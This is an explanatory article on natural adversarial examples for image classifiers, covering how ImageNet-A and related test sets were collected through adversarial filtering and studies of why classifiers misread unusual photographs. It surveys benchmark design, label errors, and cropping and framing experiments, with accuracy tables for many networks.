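# Naturally occurring images that fool image classifiers: hard photographs, unusual poses, and sketches and other renditions

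## What does it mean for an ordinary image to fool a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "lynx". Many of the best-known classifiers were trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. The better ones correctly name the object in most new photographs of the same sort, but they can fail badly on unaltered pictures that people recognise easily.

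One such picture shows an alligator swimming. When Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, ran classifiers on several images of the alligator, the predicted class changed from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". The alligator appears in ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs that the group selected because a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them and gave the correct class a confidence of 15 percent or less. They use the term "natural adversarial example" for a real, unmodified image selected because models get it wrong although people can recognise it. The word "adversarial" comes from work on attacks that compute a small, harmful change to an image's pixels.

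### From pixels to a label

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. Most of these layers slide small filters across the previous layer's output and record how strongly each filter matches at each place. Early filters tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or a wheel. Near the end, the network condenses the filter outputs into 2,048 numbers, called the features of the image.

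The final layer turns the features into one score per class. The score for class k is a weighted sum,

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of features, wₖ holds the weights for that class and bₖ is a constant. A function called softmax then converts the scores of all n classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest p, and that largest p is its confidence. Suppose a network with only three classes gives the alligator photograph these scores:

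| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| alligator | 1 | 2.7 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| cliff | 3 | 20.1 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| lynx | 2 | 7.4 | 24.5% | 11.7% |

The network outputs "cliff" with 66.5 percent confidence. Doubling every score does not change the answer but raises the confidence to 86.7 percent, so confidence depends on how far apart the scores are. Confidence is reliable only if, for example, answers given with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time, which softmax does not guarantee. The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed classes, so the network cannot output "none of these" and would give even a photograph of a teapot one of the three labels.

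During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images. This procedure does not require the features to describe the object. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of cows, which tend to appear on green pasture, so a feature that responds to grass can raise the score for "cow" much as a feature that responds to horns would. Grass is a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but does not make something a member of it, and it helps the classifier only when cows appear on grass.

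### What a test score measures

Researchers usually summarise a classifier by its top-1 accuracy, the share of test images on which the highest-scoring class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share on which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, ordinary classifiers reach a top-1 accuracy of 90 percent or more on ordinary ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

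A test score measures performance on images from one distribution, meaning all the images that a collection method would produce, weighted by how often each would turn up. The organisers of the ImageNet competition collected their 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images by the same method as the training images. The training and test distributions are therefore nearly the same, so a spurious cue that works on one will mostly work on the other.

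Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model learned from and the kind it is tested on. One measure of it is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a network computes for two sets of images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured a distance of about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets. They measured 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set, even though both contain photographs of the same kinds of things.

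### How ImageNet came to look as it does

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. *Large Scale Visual Recognition* (Deng, 2012) uses an estimate that only about one web search result in ten showed the right thing, so the team gathered 353 million candidates for the 2011 release of the full database, which held 14 million images in 22,000 categories. ImageNet-1K is a subset of the full database.

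Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, sorted the pictures. They saw a set of candidates beside a definition of the concept and clicked on the ones that showed it. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder concepts needed more votes. Deng calculated that a picture with two votes in favour and none against was 97 percent likely to show a cat, but only 83 percent likely to show a Burmese cat.

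The instructions encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter, several objects or partly hidden objects, but the test photographs still tend to be simple, clear close-ups. In the average ImageNet-1K class, the object fills 35.8 percent of the picture, compared with 24.1 percent in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. However, Russakovsky and colleagues add that the 537 ImageNet classes with the smallest objects match the PASCAL figure.

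Part of the reason is that photo-sharing sites such as Flickr hold pictures that people wanted to share, as Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet*. Few people share a picture of a chair lying on its side in a badly lit bathroom. The annotators' voting probably narrowed the selection further. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested this idea by building a version of ImageNet without having annotators look at the images. They searched LAION, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, and matched images to ImageNet's classes by caption text alone, which produced 822,000 images in 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on this set. In almost two-thirds of the classes, the images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's.

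Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that workers who see the pictures can favour typical-looking ones, whereas a caption reveals little about how typical a picture looks. They could not rerun the original votes, so they used ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the test set that records how often workers accepted each image. Its images with lower acceptance rates looked more like the caption-selected ones. This evidence is indirect, but it is what one would expect if seeing the images had influenced which ones the workers chose.

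Drawings and paintings are scarce because the annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." (quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). The rule had exceptions in practice. The class "triceratops", for example, contains many depictions because there are no photographs of live triceratops.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and CLIP

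A classifier can learn from more than ImageNet-1K. Researchers can pretrain a network on a large, general dataset and then fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on a smaller dataset that matches the task. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one network that was pretrained to predict hashtags on about a billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. A variant that needs less computation keeps the features fixed and retrains only the last layer, which holds the weights wₖ. Either way, the network can use features it learned from pictures that ImageNet lacks.

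In zero-shot classification, a model sorts images into named classes without any training on labelled examples of that task. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text, and away from those of the other 32,767 texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors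 at right angles.

To classify a photograph, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's vector and each sentence vector. It then multiplies the similarities by a scaling factor learned in training (the "temperature" setting) and applies softmax. The sentence vectors serve as the weights wₖ of an ordinary classifier, except that the text encoder produces them on demand. Because of the scaling, small differences in similarity can produce near-certainty. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for "alligator", 0.25 for "cliff" and 0.22 for "lynx". With a factor of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed, the scores become 30, 25 and 22, and the confidence in "alligator" is 99.3 percent.

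The wording of the sentence also has some effect on accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. Using the sentence instead of the bare name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 sentences added another 3.5. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2 percent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples.

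Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean generalisation to unseen datasets, but the classes in those datasets may be familiar. CLIP had very probably been trained on thousands of captioned images of alligators. The researchers' search terms for gathering the training data included every WordNet concept, and ImageNet's class names come from WordNet.

### Four ways an unmodified image can be hard

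ImageNet's photographs are mostly clear pictures of typical objects in 1,000 chosen classes. An ordinary image can depart from that in several directions.

The object may look much as it always does while the background, lighting or surrounding objects are unusual for its class. ImageNet-A collects photographs of this sort from 200 ImageNet classes.

The object may be in an unusual pose, such as a chair lying on its back and seen from above. ObjectNet consists of 50,000 photographs of household objects that paid workers took in their own homes, following instructions about rotation, camera angle and room. Barbu and colleagues made the pictures easier than ImageNet's in other respects, with the object near the centre and rarely hidden, so that the difficulty would come mainly from those three factors.

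The image may be a rendition, which is any depiction of the object other than an ordinary photograph, such as a sketch, cartoon, toy or sculpture. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of various kinds in 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

An image can also fool a classifier when its object belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. A ResNet-50 assigned each of them to one of those classes with high confidence. One example is a Tyrannosaurus, since ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for Tyrannosaurus. No label is right for such an image, so the best a classifier can do is give every label low confidence.

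### When a failure is informative

A wrong answer reveals a weakness in the model only if the label is right and people can classify the same image correctly. A photograph too blurred for anyone to recognise reveals little about the classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students label about 90 percent of ImageNet-A correctly, and Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary figure of around 95 percent for seven annotators on ObjectNet. Both are small, informal measurements, but they leave little doubt that most of the images are recognisable. Hendrycks and colleagues also kept to classes where a mistake would be egregious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, because few people can tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier.

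An image's label can be accurate without being the only correct answer. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found five errors, an accuracy of 99.7 percent, but they were checking whether the named object was in the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the search query set each label before any worker saw the image, and the worker only confirmed that the picture contained such an object. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it may therefore be labeled "desk", and a model that answers "laptop" is marked wrong even though the picture contains one.

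A common problem is that a model can be marked wrong for naming a second object that is in the picture. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a re-check of the 50,000 validation images in which a group of models first proposed labels. At least one model disagreed with the original label on 24,889 images, about half the set. For these, the researchers asked people which of the proposed labels were truly present, with five raters answering each question. The makers of ImageNet-A had the same problem when they filtered photographs for models' mistakes, so they had graduate students memorise the classes and pick out by hand the photographs that showed only one of them.

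## How were photographs that fool classifiers found, and do they fool other models?

Photographs that fool a good classifier are rare, so researchers who want thousands of them use a classifier to search. In adversarial filtering, they run a fixed model over a large pool of candidates and keep the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues built the first image dataset collected this way, ImageNet-A.

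### Collecting ImageNet-A

The group first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They avoided classes that people easily confuse, rare ones ("snow leopard"), products whose appearance had changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague ones ("spiral") and ones that usually form the background of a picture ("valley"). They also avoided classes that tend to overlap, such as "sink", "medicine cabinet" and "pill bottle".

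They then downloaded pictures for each class, using the labels and tags that users had supplied. The sources included Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website with millions of user-labelled pictures of animals. ImageNet's own test set was too small, because in some classes none of its photographs would have passed the first round of filtering.

Two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K filtered the photographs. The group fine-tuned one on the 200 chosen classes and ignored the other's scores for the remaining 800 classes. Each network classified ten different crops of every photograph, and a photograph was removed if either network got any crop right. The 15 percent limit on confidence in the correct class applied to both networks.

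Some mistakes, such as confusions between Persian cats and lynxes, came up far more often than others. To get a wider range of errors, the group let each confusion appear at most 15 times on the shortlist. The graduate students then made the final selection by hand. The figures for dragonflies show how much each step removed:

| Step | Dragonfly photographs left | Share of the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
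| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| Filter with the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| Limit each confusion to 15 | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| Select by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one photograph in a thousand made it into the dataset, although Hendrycks and colleagues say they could have picked hundreds more with more time. The mistakes also varied widely. A shortlist of 1,452 dragonfly photographs, with at most 15 for each wrong label, must include at least 97 different wrong labels.

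Photographs that a network got wrong in nine crops out of ten were still removed, so the 11 percent is not ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies. Researchers can use ImageNet-A to test whether different classifiers fail on the same photographs, but because of this filtering they can't use it to measure how often classifiers fail on ordinary ones.

### Results for other networks

The two filtering networks score zero on ImageNet-A because it contains only photographs that both misclassified. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that any classifier that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up only of those mistakes. Other networks' scores are more informative. Suppose two networks each misclassify 10 percent of photographs. The second will correctly classify about 90 percent of the photographs the first gets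 wrong if their errors are unrelated, and none of them if both fail on exactly the same photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks that had played no part in the filtering, including a new ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
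| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5 percent accuracy. People reach roughly 90 percent on ImageNet-A, as do ordinary classifiers on standard photographs of the same classes. These networks therefore make many of the same errors, even when their designs are quite different.

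A model's design still affects its accuracy. ResNet-152 has three times as many layers as ResNet-50 and did somewhat better. Res2Net networks, whose layers process the picture at several scales at once, did much better than ResNets of the same depth. DeiT is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others, without sliding filters across it. DeiT-small has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50 and scored 4.5 points higher.

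Part of DeiT's lead may have other causes. Its training included Mixup, which raised a ResNet-50's score by more than 4 points. Resolution matters too. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that a group of modified ResNets scored lower than DeiT on ImageNet-A at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, but larger inputs, such as 320 by 320, narrowed the gap significantly. This may be because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than those in ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a higher resolution leaves more pixels on the object.

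Data augmentation alters the training pictures so that the network learns from more varied ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several kinds on a ResNet-50 with a baseline accuracy of 2.17 percent. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, raised accuracy to 3.8 percent. Cutout, which hides a random patch, raised it to 4.4 percent, and Mixup, which averages two pictures and their labels, raised it to 6.6 percent. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, did best at 7.3 percent, still only about 5 points above the baseline. Training on restyled images hardly helped, and training against pixel attacks lowered accuracy slightly. Pretraining on 14 million labelled images helped more, raising accuracy to 11.4 percent, and models trained on far larger web collections have since done much better.

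The group also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of the hard photographs in ImageNet-A and tested it on the other 20 percent, where its accuracy stayed below 2 percent. If the photographs had all fooled the network through one simple pattern, it could probably have learned to correct for it. But the training set had only 6,000 images, or about 30 per class, so training on more photographs of this kind might still help.

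### Where the method came from

Language researchers were already using adversarial filtering to remove accidental clues from multiple-choice tests. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it to build 113,000 questions, each with the start of a video caption and four possible endings. In one, a woman sits down at a piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. When people write the wrong endings, their style leaves clues that a program can detect without understanding the scene.

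The team therefore had a language model generate 1,023 endings for each caption and filtered them in rounds. In each round, they split the questions at random into two parts and trained simple classifiers on one part to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other part, they replaced generated endings that the classifiers correctly identified with ones that fooled them. They continued until the classifiers did little better than chance, and paid workers then checked the questions. People answered 88 percent correctly and the best models fewer than 60 percent.

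Two months later the language model BERT reached 86 percent. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the endings without the start of the caption, and its accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 74.8 percent, so the endings were enough to identify most of the answers. The simple classifiers used as filters had missed clues that BERT could use. The team then built a new test, also called HellaSwag, by generating endings with a better language model and filtering them with BERT itself. People got 95.6 percent right and BERT got 47.3 percent, while guessing would give 25 percent.

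The AFLite algorithm filters a dataset that already exists, so nobody has to generate wrong answers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works. A network first turns every example into a list of features. The program then splits the examples at random many times, each time training a simple classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels of the rest. Every example i gets a predictability score:

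score(i) = correct predictions for i ÷ all predictions for i

Each example's score uses only predictions from rounds in which that example was left out of training. The program removes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the process until the dataset reaches a target size or no remaining score is above a threshold.

Le Bras and colleagues applied this to ImageNet and stopped when 40 percent of the images were left. The remaining images were more varied than the removed ones, and included pictures of a butterfly's cocoon and of chickadees in unusual poses. An EfficientNet-B7 network was 84.4 percent accurate on the original validation set and 63.5 percent accurate after filtering. Training on a random 40 percent of ImageNet gave 78.8 percent, so having less training data explains only a small part of the drop.

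AFLite removes the easiest examples and keeps the rest, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest. They had some reason to doubt that their photographs would fool other networks. In one language test filtered with BERT, the examples that BERT got wrong did not reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker model. ImageNet-A's photographs fool other networks more reliably, plausibly because its filter was strict. If two networks each misclassify ten crops of a photograph and give the correct class less than 15 percent confidence, a slightly different network is unlikely to get it right.

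The drawback is that ImageNet-A barely distinguishes between weaker networks. AlexNet, from 2012, is far less accurate than DenseNet-121 on ordinary photographs, but on this test their accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point.

### What filtering does to comparisons

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several sets of unmodified images. On most of these sets, a model's accuracy rose steadily with its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, but above ResNet-50's accuracy, every percentage point gained on ImageNet brought a gain of at least 8 percent.

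The bend's position comes from using ResNet-50 as the filter. Simple arithmetic explains much of the steep rise. If the filtering model gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong and those 100 become the test, a new model that corrects ten of the errors gains one percentage point on the full pool and ten on the test. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. On unfiltered sets, models lost less accuracy at first, but later models were slow to recover it.

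The same pool illustrates an objection from Bowman and Dahl, who were writing about language tests:

| Model | Errors on the 100 filtered photographs | Errors on the other 900 | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the filtered test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering model | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 80 | 0 | 92% | 20% |

Model A is no better than the filtering model, but it makes different mistakes, half of them on photographs that the test leaves out. Model B is the best of the three, but it scores far below model A on the filtered test. Bowman and Dahl worry that researchers will have an incentive to build models that are different without being better. They add that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model has already mastered them.

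This is a strong argument against replacing an ordinary test with a filtered one. It is much weaker when researchers report both, as they usually do with ImageNet and ImageNet-A, because model A's new errors would show up in its ordinary ImageNet score. Bowman and Dahl themselves think occasional adversarial competitions could be useful alongside a conventional benchmark.

Filtering may also be unfair to models that resemble the filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. Nearly every model scored lower on the filtered tests, and stronger filters generally made the tests harder. But the models' ranking depended on the filter. Models built on the same pretrained network as the filter typically fell several places, and none of them rose.

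ImageNet-A shows this effect faintly. AlexNet scored 1.77 percent and ResNet-18 only 1.15, although ResNet-18 is much more accurate on ordinary photographs. VGG16, an older network, scored 2.63 percent against ResNet-50's 2.17. Each gap is a few dozen images out of 7,500, which is tiny next to the fall from 90 percent. But the Res2Net networks, which share ResNet's basic layout, were among the best in the table.

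Phang and colleagues partly defend the method. On one of their tests, where guessing would score about 33 percent, every model scored roughly 35 to 45 percent when the strongest filters were used. When scores are that close, a few answers can change the models' ranking, so some instability is likely in any very hard test. HellaSwag also supports the method, because BERT was the filter and still came first among the models tested. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several different filters might reduce the unfairness. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it.

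### Filtering also collects wrong labels

If a photograph of a wasp is labelled "bee", a good classifier will probably classify it as a wasp, and the filter will keep the photograph as an error. Suppose that 1 percent of a pool of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and that the filtering model correctly classifies 90 percent of the rest. The filtered set then contains 99 real errors and the 10 mislabelled photographs, so about 9 percent of its labels are wrong. A model that is 98 percent accurate would make only about 20 real errors, and the same 10 mislabelled photographs would make up a third of the set. Labels therefore need more careful checking when the filtering model is more accurate.

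*Are we done with ImageNet?* reports that when people reviewed supposed mistakes by ImageNet models, they judged a significant share of the models' answers to be correct and could not decide about some others. Phang and colleagues filtered language tests and found that the original annotators had disagreed more about the examples that remained, especially after stronger filtering. Some of those examples may be truly ambiguous, but Phang and colleagues think they can be useful if researchers score models against the whole spread of human answers. Removing easy examples also makes a test harder for people. Le Bras and colleagues found that human accuracy on one language test fell from 88.1 to 77.8 percent after filtering, while the best model's fell from 92.6 to 62.6 percent.

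ImageNet-A seems to have avoided the worst of the mislabelling because its images were selected by hand. For *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two judges examined 600 of them. They agreed that 4.0 percent were mislabelled, and 15.8 percent were called mislabelled by at least one judge. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that classifiers had failed on, an estimated 36 percent of the labels are wrong, or 44 percent after a correction to the estimate. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and others come from ObjectNet and collections of sketches.

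*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) puts the rate of label errors in the ordinary ImageNet validation set at about 6 percent based on an automatic search, and closer to 20 percent based on an expert review that also counted pictures with more than one valid label. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error, so they can't be compared directly with the ImageNet-A figure. Even so, wrong labels can explain only a small part of a fall in accuracy from 90 percent to 2 percent.

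### Filtering with newer models

ImageNet-A is still used regularly. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses it as one of the standard tests of how CLIP models perform under distribution shift. Much of the newer filtering work is on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and can answer questions about a picture.

Some of this work follows the older practice of removing easy examples. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) introduced HAERAE-Vision, a test made up of real questions that people asked about their own images. Its developers removed the questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 solved easily. Seven native Korean speakers then checked the remaining items and dropped any that even one of them flagged.

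Filtering can also target questions that a model can answer without looking at the picture. The test in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) asks about real photographs, and some of its questions have no answer in the image. Its developers gave a vision-language model only the text of each question and kept the third it found hardest. This step and others reduced 30,386 questions to 1,852. Like SWAG's filter, this one removes clues in the wording, and a question can pass it even if every model answers correctly when shown the picture.

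To find faulty questions for *DatBench* (2026), the data company DatologyAI ran 27 small and medium-sized vision-language models on 33 existing datasets and flagged the items that all of them got wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared each flagged item with its official answer. DatologyAI removed items with wrong official answers, ambiguous questions or images too blurred to answer from. This removed 42 percent of the items on spatial reasoning, mostly because of low resolution, and 24 percent of MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. It removed less than 1 percent of the items on locating objects.

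DatologyAI acknowledges that the judge may have discarded some valid questions. It reserved up to a fifth of each final test for questions that none of the 27 models had answered correctly and that had passed the judge's check.

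## Why do classifiers misread these photographs?

While building ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs, and they describe several recurring kinds of classifier mistake.

Some mistakes came from applying a class too broadly. Networks confused metal with sundials, and thin lines spreading out from a point with the harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They also applied "tricycle" to bicycles and circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators. Other mistakes seemed to come from relying too much on colour and texture, as in some of the dragonfly photographs. Background objects could also lead to the wrong class. A hummingbird feeder led to "hummingbird", snow to "shovel", a dumpster to "garbage truck" and leafy branches to "capuchin". A small change in the picture could also lead to an unrelated answer, as with the swimming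 alligator.

These are impressions from looking at examples. The group didn't count how many mistakes were of each kind, and they altered only one photograph to check a suspected cause. A network had classified that photograph as "banana" with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the group changed its colours.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, suspected that the background mattered more than the original paper suggested. They compared the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ImageNet. The ImageNet-A scenes were more cluttered, many of the animals were much smaller, and some stingrays were on the shore or in the air instead of in the water.

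They then made heatmaps for 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A. A heatmap marks the regions of a picture that contributed most to the score of a given class. The network, a ResNeXt-50, got only six right. In about 70 percent of the others, the regions that supported the wrong answer didn't overlap the object at all. For example, the network labelled one stingray "volcano" with 87.8 percent confidence, mostly because of the ground around it. Heatmaps for the correct class, however, often highlighted the animal. The network had apparently found some evidence for the right answer, but the background outweighed it.

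### Cropping to the object

If the background causes the errors, removing it should reduce them. Ten volunteers drew a rectangle around the object in each photograph, and Li and colleagues gave networks only the part of the image inside the rectangle.

In practice, no one draws a box around the object for a classifier, so the group also tried an object detector, which proposes boxes and labels what is in each one. They trained it on 110,664 ImageNet photographs that already had boxes and used the label of its most confident box as the answer. The table gives each method's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

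| Network | Whole photograph | With a detector | Cropped by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 14.17% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

AdvProp adds images altered by pixel attacks to the training examples. "SE" marks a ResNeXt with an added step that strengthens or weakens whole filters depending on the picture. That step more than doubled the accuracy of the plain classifier but made no difference to the detector. Li and colleagues suggest that the step and the detector both reduce the influence of the background, so combining them adds little.

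The ResNet-50 row is the weakest evidence. This network starts at zero only because the images were chosen from those it misclassified, so almost any change will raise its score. A newly trained copy gets 2.17 percent without any cropping. The other networks, which played no part in the selection, also improved, by 11 to 29 points.

The detector results have a different weakness. Most of the detectors had extra training on the 200 classes, which may account for part of their lead. EfficientNet-B7 had no extra training because the group didn't have the resources to retrain it. Instead, they used a ResNeXt-based detector to propose 20 regions and classified each one with the unchanged EfficientNet. Its accuracy still rose by nearly 8 points.

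In ordinary photographs, the background helps classifiers more often than it hinders them. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) blacked out everything outside the object's bounding box in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75 to 68.02 percent. The pictures it newly misclassified included a goose and a parachute.

### Less background or a bigger object?

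Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object. The network takes an input of fixed size, so the program enlarges the cropped area to fill it, and a fox that was 50 pixels wide may become 224 pixels wide. The gain could therefore come from the missing background or from the extra detail on the object.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues calculated how large each object would be if the whole photograph were scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. ResNet-50 can also take inputs of 112 by 112, 56 by 56 and so on, so they could show it each cropped object at about the size it would have in the scaled photograph. For example, they gave it the crop of a 107 by 73 pixel object at 112 by 112. They sorted all 7,373 crops into five groups by input size, then repeated the test with every input twice as wide and twice as high.

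| Object's longer side, as a share of the frame | Photographs | Accuracy near original size | Accuracy at double size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| 1/16 or less | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |
| All | 7,373 | 16.94% | 27.03% |

With little enlargement of the crops, accuracy rose from 0 to 16.94 percent. Enlarging every crop to the usual 224 by 224 pixels raised it to 25.17 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the first gain mainly to removing the background and the second to the larger object.

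The split is only approximate. An object can grow to almost twice its width within its group, so enlargement also accounts for some of the first step. About 2 points of that step probably arise only because the photographs were chosen to fool ResNet-50, and the test covered no other network. But a separate result supports the same conclusion. Enlarging whole photographs to 800 by 600 pixels, background included, raised ResNet-50's accuracy only to 3.91 percent, even after extra training at that size. More pixels seem to help much more once the distractions are gone.

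The top row of the table covers 2,140 photographs, more than a quarter of the set, in which the object was already large before cropping. ResNet-50 still got 88 percent of them wrong after cropping removed the remaining background. A photograph of a large object could enter ImageNet-A only if something other than the object's size fooled the filter, such as an odd pose, poor light or an obstruction.

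### People and networks on well-framed photographs

Li and colleagues built a second dataset, ImageNet-A-Plus, to study this remaining difficulty. They dropped photographs in which the object's share of the picture was less than an eighth of the ImageNet average for its class, as well as those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping. They trimmed the background of the rest until the object's share matched the class average, which is 12 percent for a volleyball and 68 percent for a red fox. This left 3,286 photographs framed much like ordinary ones.

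Accuracy was only modestly higher on these photographs than on the untrimmed versions. It rose from 35.48 to 49.57 percent for EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp and from 5.23 to 13.39 percent for ResNeXt-101. ResNet-50 made familiar mistakes. It took a chameleon for a lynx and a red fox for a flamingo, perhaps because of the animals' unusual outlines, and a monarch butterfly behind gauze for an apron.

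The group tested people on 600 of the photographs. Four young adults first studied three training pictures of each class and then had to reach 90 percent accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two failed and dropped out. The other two scored 79.5 and 76.7 percent on ImageNet-A-Plus, nearly 30 points above the best network.

Two people are a very small sample, and both had passed a test that half the candidates failed. Their scores are lower than the 90 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their students on ImageNet-A, so people have some trouble with these photographs too. Both people were right on 384 of the 600, and at least one was right on 553, or 92 percent, so most of the photographs are recognisable, although one person may miss what another sees. The networks also did better on the photographs that both people got right and worst on those that neither did.

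### Zooming without knowing where the object is

Taesiri and colleagues varied the framing systematically. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each size, they divided the photograph into a three-by-three grid and took a 224 by 224 pixel crop centred on each cell, filling any area beyond the photograph's edge with black. This produced 36 × 9 = 324 versions of each photograph, some magnified and some shrunk.

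Taesiri and colleagues first counted a photograph as solved if a network classified any of its 324 versions correctly. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 solved 66.68 percent of photographs, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 solved 78.03 percent and CLIP solved 98.45 percent. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, AlexNet solved 90.03 percent. They think this supports the idea that better classifiers may owe much of their progress to framing, and less to better features.

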